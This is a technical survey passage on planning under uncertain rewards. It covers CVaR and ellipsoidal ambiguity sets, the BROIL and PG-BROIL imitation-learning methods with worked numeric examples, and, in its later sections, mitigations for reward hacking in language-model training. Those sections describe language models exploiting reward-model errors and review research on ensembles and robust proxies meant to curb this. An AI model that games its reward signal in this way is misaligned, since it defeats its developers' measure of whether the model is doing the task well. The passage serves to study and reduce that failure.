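The methods for uncertain transitions bound one Bellman update at a time, divide δ among the states, and add up the margins. A planner who knows the dynamics but is unsure about the reward needs none of these steps.

Reward uncertainty arises when a planner has to infer what someone wants. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function by observing an expert carry out a task. Brown and colleagues note that an infinite number of reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, so a Bayesian planner has a posterior over them. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum comes to an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The planner can predict where the robot will go but doesn't know how good or bad it is to drive over the pattern.

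### One percentile for the whole return

With known transitions the return u·r is linear in r, so Gupta's theorems apply to the return of a complete policy and not only to a single update. A closed, convex set ℛ of reward vectors meets the guarantee exactly when, for every u,

min over r in ℛ of u·r ≤ VaR_δ[u·r],

where the right-hand side is the lower δ-quantile of the return over the posterior.

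Each policy has one such condition, at the full level δ. Petrik and Russell's sets for uncertain transitions need wider margins as the number of state-action pairs grows, because of the union bound. With uncertain rewards, the margin for a normally distributed error at δ = 5% stays at 1.645 standard deviations for any number of states. Rectangularity is unnecessary because nature picks one reward vector for all states together, and independent errors in different states can partly cancel.

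This approach also preserves dependencies between the rewards of different states. Brown and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features, r = Φw, where Φ lists the features of every state-action pair and w holds the unknown weights. The return is then μ·w, where μ = Φᵀu is the expected discounted amount of each feature that the policy encounters. If all red flooring shares one unknown weight, an error in that weight affects every red patch in the same direction, and the percentile of μ·w accounts for this. The number of unknown weights equals the number of features, regardless of the number of states.

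Delage and Mannor's percentile problem is NP-hard for general reward distributions, even though the expected return is linear in the rewards. For a Gaussian posterior, it reduces to maximizing the worst-case return over the sufficient ellipsoid, which has radius Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).

### Ten uncertain rewards

Suppose the reward has ten components, and the posterior for each is an independent normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A policy weights each component by 0.1, and the alternative is an option known to pay 0. (This is the earlier example of ten projects, with the returns divided by ten.) The policy's return has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.316. At δ = 5%, four ways of computing a lower bound give:

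| Set | Size, in standard deviations | Lower bound | Probability that the set contains the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient ellipsoid | 1.645 | 0.48 | 1.2% |
| CVaR ellipsoid | 2.06 | 0.35 | 6.5% |
| Credible ellipsoid | 4.28 | −0.35 | 95% |
| Box with a union bound | 2.58 for each component | −1.58 | 95% |

The CVaR of a normal distribution at this level is 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, so it is also a worst case over an ellipsoid. The box has a separate lower limit for each of the ten components. Each limit fails with probability 0.5%, so all ten hold with probability 95%.

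A planner who uses the sufficient ellipsoid or CVaR accepts the policy. A planner who uses the credible ellipsoid or the box chooses the option that returns 0, even though the policy has a 0.08% probability of returning less than 0.

The box's margin is five times the exact margin. Setting all ten components to their limits at once contributes a factor of 3.2, and the union bound contributes a factor of 1.6. Even without the union bound, the box would give −0.64.

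Dropping the containment requirement does not always change the decision. Gupta's general-purpose ellipsoid, with a radius of 4.36, gives a bound of −0.38, slightly below the credible ellipsoid's.

### A sufficient set for any posterior

Reward posteriors are often far from normal, since the same demonstrations may support several quite different explanations of what the expert wants. The percentile then may not be convex in the policy, and there may be no smallest sufficient set. CVaR gives a sufficient set for every posterior.

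Let r₁, …, r_N be posterior samples of the reward vector, each with weight 1/N. Suppose nature may replace the weights with new ones, q₁, …, q_N, as long as they sum to 1 and none is more than 1/δ times its original value. To make the average return as low as possible, nature gives the worst sample the highest weight allowed, then the next worst, and so on. The weights reach a total of 1 after exactly the worst δ share of the samples, so the lowest average is the CVaR:

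CVaR = min over q of Σ q_i (u·r_i) = min over q of u·(Σ q_i r_i).

The second equality holds because the return is linear in the reward. CVaR is therefore the worst-case return over the set

ℛ = {Σ q_i r_i : q_i ≥ 0, Σ q_i = 1, q_i ≤ 1/(δN)}.

The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) gives the general form of this set, which allows samples to have unequal probabilities. With 100 equally weighted samples and δ = 5%, the set is the smallest convex set that contains every average of five samples.

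The set is convex because the average of two permitted lists of weights is also permitted. It is sufficient because CVaR is never above VaR, so the worst case over ℛ is at or below the δ-quantile for every u. Unlike a set fitted by RSVF, its definition does not depend on u, so the same set gives a valid bound for each policy taken separately.

*On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) proves, more generally, that a risk measure is coherent if and only if it is a worst case over some non-empty convex set. Coherence requires, among other things, that the risk of two combined positions never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. CVaR is coherent but VaR is not, so no convex set reproduces the percentile exactly for every posterior.

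The CVaR set is never larger than Gupta's general-purpose ellipsoid. The ratios of the new weights to the original ones average 1 and are at most 1/δ, so their variance is at most 1/δ − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, reweighting can lower the mean return by at most √(1/δ − 1) standard deviations, which is the ellipsoid's radius. For a normal posterior at δ = 5%, the CVaR set has less than half that radius.

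CVaR can be harder to estimate than VaR. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* tests this with two actions whose rewards follow a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, where the second action is always better by a fixed amount. With 1,000 reward samples for each action, a planner who compared estimated VaRs picked the better action more often than one who compared estimated CVaRs. The difference grew as the tails became heavier. This is a serious objection to using CVaR when the samples are observed rewards and more are hard to get. It matters less for posterior samples, because more can be drawn with only extra computing time.

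### Members of the CVaR set are mixtures

Most members of the CVaR set are not reward functions that anyone believes to be true. Suppose the vacuum robot can cross an unfamiliar patch of floor or stay where it is. Crossing is worth 1 if the patch is ordinary and −20 if it is hazardous, staying is worth 0, and the posterior probability of a hazard is 4%. At δ = 5%, nature may multiply that probability by up to 20, to 80%. The CVaR set therefore contains every value for the patch between 1 and

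0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 1 = −15.8.

The value −15.8 is the expected reward under a more pessimistic belief, not a possible value of the patch, which is worth either 1 or −20. If the patch is hazardous, its true value of −20 is outside the set. The set would include −20 if the probability of a hazard were at least 5%, because nature could then put all the weight on the hazardous hypothesis.

Crossing has a mean return of 0.16 and a VaR of 1, so both criteria favour crossing. CVaR favours staying because it averages the return over the worst 5% of cases. The 95% guarantee does not require this caution, since the return from crossing is at least 1 with probability 96%.

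With 1,000 equally weighted samples, no single sample can have more than 2% of the new weight. A worst-case rule that treats each sample as a separate hypothesis has no such limit, so one extreme sample can determine the policy. That rule is CVaR with δ at most 1/N. It becomes more cautious as the planner draws more samples, even though the posterior has not changed.

### Which reward hypotheses matter

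A planner who wants a worst-case rule over a short list of reward hypotheses needs to consider more than probability when choosing which hypotheses to include.

Suppose there are now ten unfamiliar patches, and the robot must make many crossings. The posterior gives 60% to the hypothesis that all the patches are ordinary, and 4% to each of ten hypotheses in which a different patch is hazardous. If the robot must always use the same patch, any choice returns 1 per crossing with probability 96%. A set that contains only the all-ordinary hypothesis therefore gives a valid 95% bound for each available policy.

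If the robot may spread its crossings evenly over the patches, the same set is no longer sufficient, even though the hypotheses and their probabilities have not changed. The set still gives a bound of 1, but there is a 40% probability that some patch is hazardous, in which case the average return per crossing is −1.1.

A 95% credible region can leave out one of the ten hazard hypotheses, but not two. Under the worst-case rule, the robot then crosses the one patch whose hazard is missing from the region. The choice of which hypothesis to leave out therefore determines the route, without any evidence that this patch is safer than the others. CVaR is −15.8 for always using one patch, whichever it is, and −1.1 for spreading the crossings, so by this measure a robot that can stay where it is should do so.

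Another weakness of a probability threshold is that it depends on how finely the planner divides the hypotheses. Suppose a single patch is hazardous with probability 6%, and the planner lists ten kinds of hazard at 0.6% each. A rule that keeps only hypotheses above 1% drops all ten and gives a bound of 1, which is false with probability 6%. If the planner had listed the hazards as one hypothesis, the rule would have kept it. The CVaR set is the same in both cases if every kind of hazard is worth −20, because the set allows the weights of all ten kinds to rise together.

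Some hypotheses about the reward are redundant, however probable they are. For example, the machine with a known survival probability of 0.9 might earn 1 per period while working and nothing once broken, or 0.1 per period while working and 1 per period forever once broken. Although these two reward functions value breakdowns in opposite ways, the planner needs only one of them, because running the machine returns 5.26 under both and selling it returns 2.8 under both.

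This follows from the flow constraint on u, which implies that adding h(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) to the reward for each action changes every policy's return by the same amount, q·h. Here h(s) can be any number for each state, and q is the starting distribution. In the machine example, h is 10 for the broken state and 0 elsewhere, so q·h is 0 and the returns do not change.

### What a missing hypothesis means

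A sufficient set can exclude plausible rewards. In the ten-component example, the reward vector with first component −1 and the other nine equal to 1 is at a distance of 2 from the posterior mean. About 95% of posterior samples are farther from the mean than this, yet the vector lies outside the sufficient ellipsoid.

The absence of this hypothesis does no harm. Under it, the policy that weights all ten components equally would return 0.8, which is above its bound of 0.48. A policy that depended only on the first component would return −1, which is below its bound of −0.64, but the posterior probability that the first component is −1 or lower is only 2.3%, so that bound still holds with probability 95%.

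The vectors inside the ellipsoid are also unlike typical posterior samples. The worst case for the equally weighted policy has all ten components at 0.48, whereas a posterior sample usually has scattered components, some well above 1 and one or two below 0. A sufficient set must contain vectors that are bad enough in each direction, but they need not resemble the true vector.

A reviewer who wants to know whether the policy is safe under a particular reward function learns more by computing the policy's return under that function and comparing it with the bound than by checking whether the function is in the set. If the return is at or above the bound, it does not matter whether the function is in the set. If the return is below the bound, the function is one of the cases that the guarantee excludes, which have a total posterior probability of at most 5%.

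### The case for covering the true reward

A set that covers the true reward supports more uses than a sufficient set does, such as making several decisions with the same posterior. Suppose ten teams each deploy a policy that depends on a different one of the ten components. The sufficient ellipsoid gives each team a bound of −0.64, but there is a 40% probability that at least one of these bounds is false. If all ten bounds need to be true, the teams could use the box, which gives each of them −1.58 and holds for all ten together with probability 95%. The credible ellipsoid gives a looser bound of −3.28. The box was the worst choice for the single policy that combines the components, so the best covering set also depends on its use.

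Credible regions are also useful for questions that are not linear in the reward. Gupta points out that a credible region gives valid bounds for all measurable functions of the unknown parameters, while the smaller sets protect only concave constraints. An important example is regret, the gap between a policy's return and the return of the best available policy under the true reward. Regret is a maximum of linear functions of r, so it is convex, and the theorems for the smaller sets do not cover an upper limit on it.

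A sufficient set can fail badly here, as in the ten-component example if the planner could also have chosen to depend on any one component alone. The equally weighted policy's highest regret over the sufficient ellipsoid is then 1.56, but its true regret exceeds this with a probability of more than 40%. Its highest regret over the credible ellipsoid is 4.06, which is a valid but very loose bound. Regret relative to a fixed baseline, such as the expert's own policy, avoids this problem because the difference in return is (u − u_E)·r, which is linear in r, where u_E is the baseline's occupancy vector.

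If the dynamics later change, the Gaussian ellipsoid and the CVaR set still give valid bounds once the planner recomputes the occupancy vectors, because their bounds hold for every u. A list of reward functions that the planner has shortened to suit the available policies may no longer give a valid bound. For example, if a new model of the machine survives with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, running it returns 3.57 under the first of the two reward functions above and 6.79 under the second. A planner who had kept only the second would now overstate the guarantee.

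Auditing is easier with a credible region because reviewers can read it directly. It can be published once, and reviewers can check whether it contains their own reward function before anyone has proposed a policy. The check against the bound works for one policy at a time and requires the reviewer to know that policy's occupancy vector.

The remaining argument is that the posterior may be wrong. Suppose each pair of the ten components has a correlation of 0.3 that the planner has overlooked. The standard deviation of the return is then 0.61 instead of 0.32, and the bound of 0.48 is false with a probability of about 20%. The correct 95% bound is almost 0, so the policy is no longer clearly better than the alternative. The credible ellipsoid's bound of −0.35 is false with a probability of 1.3%. The box is valid whatever the correlations are, because the union bound does not assume independence.

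The credible ellipsoid's protection comes from the number of parameters and is unrelated to how reliable the posterior is. A planner who distrusts the posterior can choose directly how much error to allow for. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* considers every reward distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the assumed one, and proves that the worst-case percentile problem is the same as the ordinary percentile problem at an adjusted risk level. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) assumes the planner knows only some moments of the reward distribution, or only that the distribution is close to a reference distribution. In many of these cases, the problem is still a second-order cone program.

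Some evidence also suggests that moderate errors in the prior do little harm. In the portfolio problem, Gupta drew 100 random priors at each of seven strengths, ranging from 0.1 to 1.5 times the weight of the data. With most of these priors, the near-optimal sets still outperformed the confidence regions. But those sets are larger than the smallest sufficient ones, and the data in that problem would eventually have corrected any of the priors.

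Demonstrations may never correct a prior over rewards. Gupta's large-sample results assume that the data eventually identify the true parameter. But if an expert always walks around a red patch, the demonstrations show only that crossing it is worse than the detour, not how much worse, however many there are. The posterior probability of a severe hazard therefore still depends on the prior. So does a credible region, since it comes from the same posterior. If the prior rules out any value below −5, the region will not include the true value of a patch worth −20.

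## Methods for posterior samples of rewards, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Brown and colleagues based a planning algorithm, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), on the CVaR set. When the transitions are known, the planner only has to draw reward functions from a posterior and solve one linear program.

### From demonstrations to a linear program

BROIL gets its posterior from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the demonstrator usually, but not always, picks good actions. Under a reward function r, the demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the return from taking a and then acting optimally for r. The likelihood of r is the product of these probabilities over all demonstrated actions. Brown and colleagues set β to 10 and sample feature weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each step of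 the sampler requires solving an MDP to find Q, which makes the posterior hard to obtain in complex control tasks.

Let r₁, …, r_N be the sampled reward vectors and p₁, …, p_N their probabilities. BROIL chooses the occupancy vector u, a number σ and one number z_i for each sample to

maximize λ Σ p_i (u·r_i) + (1 − λ) [σ − (1/δ) Σ p_i z_i],

subject to z_i ≥ σ − u·r_i and z_i ≥ 0 for every i, u ≥ 0, and the usual flow constraint on u.

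The first sum is the mean return and the square bracket is the CVaR. Each z_i is the amount by which the return under sample i falls short of σ, and the best σ is the δ-quantile of the return. With 100 equally weighted samples and δ = 5%, the bracket equals σ minus a fifth of the total shortfall, which is the average of the five worst returns. (The version in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the shortfall, which would make the problem unbounded.) The program has one variable for each state-action pair, one for each sample, and σ, and a standard solver handles it in polynomial time. Solving a grid with 3,600 states took 119 seconds on a laptop.

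The weight λ runs from 0, which gives pure CVaR, to 1, which gives the best policy for the mean reward. The mixed objective is a worst case over the CVaR set after shrinking it towards the posterior mean by a factor of 1 − λ. For a normal posterior and δ = 5%, the radius is (1 − λ) × 2.06, which falls to the sufficient radius of 1.645 at λ = 0.20. A planner who chooses a larger λ can no longer report the value of the objective as a 95% bound, but can still calculate the VaR or CVaR of the finished policy separately.

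### BROIL against maximin and the mean reward

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL without demonstrations, on a maintenance problem for a machine with four stages of ageing and a discount factor of 0.95. The cost of leaving the machine alone had a gamma distribution with a low mean and a tail that grew as the machine aged, and the cost of replacing parts was normally distributed. They drew 2,000 reward functions and set δ to 1%, so the CVaR was the average over the worst 20. The mean-reward policy never replaced any parts. The pure CVaR policy always replaced them in the last stage and replaced them with some probability in the second and third. Intermediate values of λ gave up a little expected return for a large gain in CVaR.

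The second test used a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs and one demonstration that reached the exit through white cells only. The demonstration gave no information about what to do in the top right corner, where the shortest way out crossed red cells. With 2,000 posterior samples and δ = 5%, the mean-reward policy took the shortcut. BROIL avoided red cells completely when it maximized the CVaR of the difference between its own return and the demonstrator's.

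The maximin baseline was LPAL, a 2008 method by Syed, Bowling and Schapire. In the version that Brown and colleagues used, nature may choose any feature weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1. If μ and μ_E are the discounted feature counts of the policy and the demonstrator, the worst case is

min over w of w·(μ − μ_E) = −max over features j of |μ_j − μ_E,j|.

This is at most zero, and a policy reaches zero only by matching every feature count exactly. The resulting policy avoided red cells but moved so randomly that it did not always reach the exit quickly. Both forms of BROIL clearly outperformed it across the posterior samples and also outperformed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk.

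The comparison provides only limited evidence about sets. LPAL's set does not account for how likely each reward function is given the demonstration. The original LPAL also assumes that the planner knows which features are good, so a policy can score above zero by improving on the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues removed that assumption to fit their problem. The experiments did not include a maximin policy over a credible region of the same posterior, which would have tested more directly whether the set needs to contain the true reward. The comparison also favored BROIL because it measured mean return and CVaR, which BROIL maximizes.

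### A policy-gradient version

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transitions. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with a method called PG-BROIL. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score the same trajectories under every sampled reward function to estimate the return v_i for each one.
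3. Find σ by trying each v_i in turn.
4. Adjust the policy to raise a weighted sum of the returns, where sample i has weight p_i × λ, plus p_i × (1 − λ)/δ if v_i is at most σ.

Adding reward hypotheses takes more computing time but no more interaction with the environment. At λ = 0 only the worst hypotheses have weight, and training can become unstable. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 was worse than the one trained with λ = 0.2 on both mean return and CVaR. Javed and colleagues suspected that the abrupt cut-off at σ was the cause. They tried the entropic risk measure, which gives every hypothesis a weight that falls smoothly as its return rises, but the results were similar.

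The tests of PG-BROIL with human preferences isolate the effect of the risk measure fairly well, because one baseline, Bayesian REX, inferred the posterior the same way but optimized the mean reward. In the TrashBot task, a robot had to collect litter and stay out of a gray border, and it learned from only three comparisons between demonstrations. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode and Bayesian REX collected 1.6. The mean reward gave roughly equal weight to picking up litter and to being in the white area, so the Bayesian REX robot had little incentive to collect litter. Many of the sampled reward functions gave the white area a negative weight, and a policy that also had to do well under those could earn reward only by collecting litter.

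In a second task, a robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration had entered. The posterior weight for that region ranged from −1 to +1 with a positive mean. The arm trained on the mean reward spent 13.5 steps per episode in the region, while the PG-BROIL arm spent 1.7. They spent similar time at the target (94.5 and 102.0 steps, respectively). In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and none of the five baselines scored above 1.7. The TrashBot and Boxing results, however, are for the best value of λ, and the arm and Boxing experiments used only three random seeds.

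*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same contrast. The planner knows the reward of every tile in a grid except one, whose reward has a prior mean of −1 and a prior standard deviation of 10. After the demonstrations, crossing that tile is worth 8.0 under the mean reward and going around it is worth 5.2, so a planner that uses the mean crosses it. Subtracting two posterior standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the planner goes around.

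### The return-risk model

The return-risk model, from *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, also mixes a mean with a measure of risk, but it uses VaR instead of CVaR and allows the reward distribution to differ from a reference distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, by a Wasserstein distance of up to θ. The planner maximizes

u·μ − λθ‖u‖ − (1 − λ) k √(uᵀΣu),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The first penalty protects the mean return against errors in the distribution. The second is Delage and Mannor's margin for Gaussian rewards with a larger multiplier k. (The two penalties measure distance in different units, but the paper gives both the same θ.) The whole problem is still a second-order cone program.

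The multiplier k follows from a calculation of what nature can afford. Take a normal reference distribution and measure returns in standard deviations from the mean. If the planner guarantees a return k below the mean, the reference probability of falling short is less than δ whenever k is above Φ⁻¹(1 − δ). To raise it to δ, nature must take the models whose returns are just above the guaranteed level and push them down to it. The cheapest way to do so has a cost of

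k [Φ(k) − (1 − δ)] − φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)) + φ(k),

where φ is the normal density. The planner uses the smallest k at which this cost reaches θ, and the adjusted risk level is the δ that matches this k. For a planner who asks for 95%, the formula gives:

| Distance θ, in standard deviations | Multiplier k | Adjusted δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | 5% |
| 0.017 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 3.06 | 0.11% |
| 0.10 | 4.06 | 0.0025% |

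The multiplier grows quickly because nature needs to move only a few percent of the probability. An allowance of 0.11 already gives a multiplier of 4.28, which equals the radius of the 95% credible ellipsoid in the ten-component example.

The paper compares the return-risk model with a robust MDP, BROIL and the model's two components on random MDPs and on machine replacement. Each method used 100 to 500 reward samples, with 100 repetitions. The return-risk model was best or tied for best on the mean and on VaR at 5%, 10% and 15%. The robust MDP was too conservative and did poorly on most measures. Part of this result is to be expected, since the return-risk model includes its two components as special cases and the settings were chosen by cross-validation. The advantage over BROIL is also hard to attribute to one cause, because the two methods differ in the risk measure, the assumed shape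 of the distribution and the allowance for ambiguity.

### Uncertain rewards in language-model training

Developers often train a language model to produce responses that score highly under a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. A penalty with coefficient β discourages the language model from drifting far from its starting point. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the scores, which is called reward hacking. A common remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously. Coste and colleagues compared three rules in 2024: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

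Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from the entropic risk measure. If p is the distribution of the reward r for one response, the cautious reward is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)] = min over Q of (E_Q[r] + β D(Q ‖ p)),

where D is relative entropy. Nature may replace p with any distribution Q but pays for the change. In the CVaR set, by contrast, changes are free up to a fixed limit on each weight. A very large β gives the average score and a β near zero gives the lowest. If p is normal, the result is exactly the mean minus σ²/(2β).

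Hahami and colleagues point out that the variance rule can give a response a lower score than any model in the ensemble does. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and two score it at −1. With β = 0.2, the entropic rule gives −0.68 and the variance rule gives −1.18.

None of the three rules corresponds to a fixed percentile. For a normal distribution, an exact 95% margin is 1.645σ, which doubles when σ doubles, whereas the variance penalty σ²/(2β) quadruples. At σ = 2β the penalty equals one standard deviation, and the bound holds with 84% probability. At σ = 4β it equals two standard deviations, and the probability is 97.7%.

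These rules also assess each response separately, so the worst case can use a different reward model for every response. This makes the ambiguity set rectangular, which reward uncertainty does not require. Suppose one reward model scores the policy's answer to prompt A at 1 and its answer to prompt B at −1, and another model does the reverse. The policy's average score is 0 under both models, but averaging the lowest score for each answer gives −1. BROIL applies its risk measure to the return of the whole policy, so it would give 0.

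Caution has usually helped in experiments. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that it substantially reduced overoptimization in work by Coste and colleagues (2024), especially when the preference labels were noisy. But Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are correlated. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to the information that the minimum discards, though their paper contains no experiments of its own.

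Other work on language models uses the standard containment approach. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes the worst reward in a confidence region for the reward model's parameters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) picks the response with the highest lower confidence bound, which it derives from a bound on the error in the whole parameter vector. For a reward that is linear in 1,000 features, a 95% ellipsoid for all the weights has a radius of 32.8 standard deviations. As in the ten-option example, a frequentist who chooses among 100 responses only has to cover the rewards of those responses. This takes a margin of 3.29 standard deviations if the errors are normal and the candidates do not depend on the preference data.

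Some language-model training methods also apply CVaR and quantiles, but to variation across outputs rather than to uncertainty about the reward. The CVaR methods reviewed in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) average over the worst outcomes under one known reward, and *RiskPO* (2025) uses quantiles of scores across sampled answers.

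### Rewards without a common scale

Doubling a reward function does not change which policies are best, and neither does adding a constant if the MDP never ends. Preference data for a language model depend only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so they leave a constant undetermined for every prompt. A percentile or CVaR compares returns across reward functions, so the result depends on how the planner sets each function's scale and constants.

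Brown and colleagues scale every sampled weight vector to length 1. To see the effect, suppose a robot can take a long route over ten white cells or a shortcut over three white and two red ones. One hypothesis is that white and red are equally bad, and the other is that red is ten times as bad. The alternative to unit length is to let a white cell cost 1 under both hypotheses. Without discounting, the returns are:

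| Scaling | Route | Equally bad | Red ten times as bad | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit length | Long | −7.1 | −1.0 | −7.1 |
| Unit length | Shortcut | −3.5 | −2.3 | −3.5 |
| White costs 1 | Long | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| White costs 1 | Shortcut | −5 | −23 | −23 |

A worst-case planner takes the shortcut under the first scaling and the long route under the second. With unit length, a severe penalty for red cells mainly shrinks the penalty for white cells, so the planner's worst case is the hypothesis in which every step has a high penalty. The same thing seems to have happened in the gridworld experiment. When BROIL maximized the CVaR of its own return, its path crossed one red cell, and Brown and colleagues explain that it was guarding against samples with high penalties for white cells.

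Measuring return relative to a baseline policy cancels any constant added to the reward, because the constant affects both policies equally. If the baseline is a demonstrator who takes the long route, the shortcut's worst relative result is −1.3 under the first scaling and −13 under the second, so the planner takes the long route either way. But a baseline does not determine the reward's scale, which matters when the criterion averages over hypotheses. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the shortcut's average advantage is +1.1 under the first scaling and −4 under the second. CVaR has the same problem because it averages within its tail.

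Neither choice affects the posterior probability that a policy does at least as well as the baseline, because multiplying a difference by a positive number cannot change its sign. A planner can therefore ignore the scaling when checking only whether a policy beats the current one with 95% probability. To find out by how much, the planner has to tie the scale to something with a known value, such as the cost of a minute's delay.

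Using a baseline also changes what counts as risky. Javed and colleagues point out that uncertainty about a feature's reward cancels out when the policy and the demonstrator encounter that feature equally often. The planner then imitates the demonstrator where the reward is unclear and departs from the demonstration only where posterior uncertainty is low, which is sensible if the demonstrator was competent.

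Language-model methods fix the constants in similar ways. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) shifts each of several reward estimates so that its average over the responses in the data is about zero for every prompt, then takes the lowest estimate. Without this shift, an estimate might be the lowest only because its arbitrary constant is the lowest.

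### Policies that suit the samples

Like the scenario methods for the percentile criterion, BROIL tends to favour policies that happen to look good on its samples. Suppose each of 1,000 policies has a 10% posterior probability of missing its target return. Each policy then has a 5.8% chance of missing its target on five or fewer of 100 samples. About 58 of the policies would appear to meet a 95% guarantee, and an optimizer would select one of them.

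More samples solve the problem. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over a set Π of policies, the estimated success rate of every policy is at most ε too high, with probability at least 1 − ζ, if the number of samples is at least

log(|Π|/ζ) / (2ε²).

With 20 states and two actions there are 2²⁰ deterministic policies, and ε = ζ = 0.01 requires about 92,000 samples. A single policy chosen in advance would need 23,000, so selecting among a million policies only quadruples the requirement. The 2,000 samples in the BROIL experiments would give ε = 0.07 for the same policies, so a policy that fails on 5% of the samples could have a true failure rate of up to 12%. This bound is pessimistic. In the example with 1,000 policies, 2,000 samples would expose practically all of them. BROIL also allows randomized policies, of which there are infinitely many. For rewards that are linear in a few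 features, however, standard learning theory replaces log|Π| with a term that grows with the number of features.

Checking the finished policy on new posterior samples avoids the problem, as it does for uncertain transitions. The new samples must be close to independent, unlike successive draws from a Markov chain.

Reward-model ensembles are too small for either remedy, because every member requires another training run. Coste and colleagues used between three and ten members. With five, Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the estimated variance at 71%. The lowest of five independent scores is above the true 5% quantile with probability 77%, so the minimum is usually too high to serve as a 95% lower bound.

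### When the posterior is wrong

Drawing more samples from a posterior cannot show that the posterior is wrong, and optimization makes such errors worse. Suppose 1,000 candidate responses are all worth 0, and a reward model estimates each one with an independent error. According to the posterior, these errors have a standard deviation of 1, but the true standard deviation is 2. The highest estimate is then about 6.5. Subtracting 1.645 gives a lower bound of 4.8, and subtracting 4.28, the radius of the ten-parameter credible ellipsoid, gives 2.2. Both bounds are wrong because they exceed the true value of 0. With ten candidates, the highest estimate is only about 3.1, so the tighter bound of 1.4 is still wrong but the looser bound of −1.2 is correct. A looser set can cover a moderate error under weak optimization, but as optimization gets stronger, the error exceeds the extra margin.

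The two planners also choose the same response, because the posterior gives every candidate the same uncertainty. A wider margin changes the decision only when some options are more uncertain than others under the posterior, so the posterior has to be more uncertain where the reward estimates are less accurate. This is doubtful for language models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving found only a weak relation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error. They attributed this partly to the reward models being similar because they all start from the same language model. Hahami and colleagues note that training only on which response was chosen adds to the problem, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference get the same label.

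Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble of reward models works when the models make different mistakes. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a policy that maximizes the ensemble's average score quickly finds responses that some members overrate and others don't. The penalty lowers the scores of those responses, but it doesn't help with responses that every member overrates. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a good ensemble reduces reward hacking but that the hacking persists when the members share errors.

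The same limit applies to every set that a planner builds from posterior samples. Neither a tight set nor a loose one helps if no sampled reward resembles the true one. For example, if all the samples give a feature a weight of zero, its standard deviation is zero, and multiplying that by 4.28 instead of 1.645 changes nothing. PG-BROIL's robot arm avoided the unfamiliar region because some samples gave it a strongly negative weight.

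A planner can get protection of a different kind from a set that does not rely on a posterior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from an imperfect proxy reward and a trusted reference policy. They scale all rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, which settles the normalization. Their set then contains every reward function that has a given correlation c with the proxy under that policy. Any such function is c times the proxy plus √(1 − c²) times something uncorrelated with it, and the worst case works out as

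c m − √(1 − c²) √(χ² − m²),

where m is the policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its occupancies are from those of the reference policy. With c = 0.4, a policy that raises the proxy by 1 and has χ² = 1, the lowest value possible, is guaranteed a true improvement of 0.4. If it changes its behaviour in other ways too, so that χ² = 5, the worst case is −1.4.

Liu and colleagues compared this large set with a smaller one that contains only rewards that are linear in known features. They trained policies on proxy rewards in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and other problems, with five random seeds. Policies trained with each set did best in the worst case over that set's rewards. They then repeated the linear test with the features of the true reward, some of which were missing from the proxy, such as political cost in the pandemic problem. The policy trained with the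 smaller set lost much of its advantage, while the policy trained with the larger set was barely affected. In a language-model task, a model with 8 billion parameters supplied the true reward and a model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy. The large set also gave a better worst case there than a reward-model ensemble, which improved only a little on the reference policy's true reward.

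The large set protects against missing features because it limits how far the policy can move from familiar behaviour, whatever the reason for moving. However, the set allows arbitrarily bad rewards in situations that the reference policy never visits, so the planner always avoids those situations, however good they may be. The guarantee also depends on c, which no one can measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values of c and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring.
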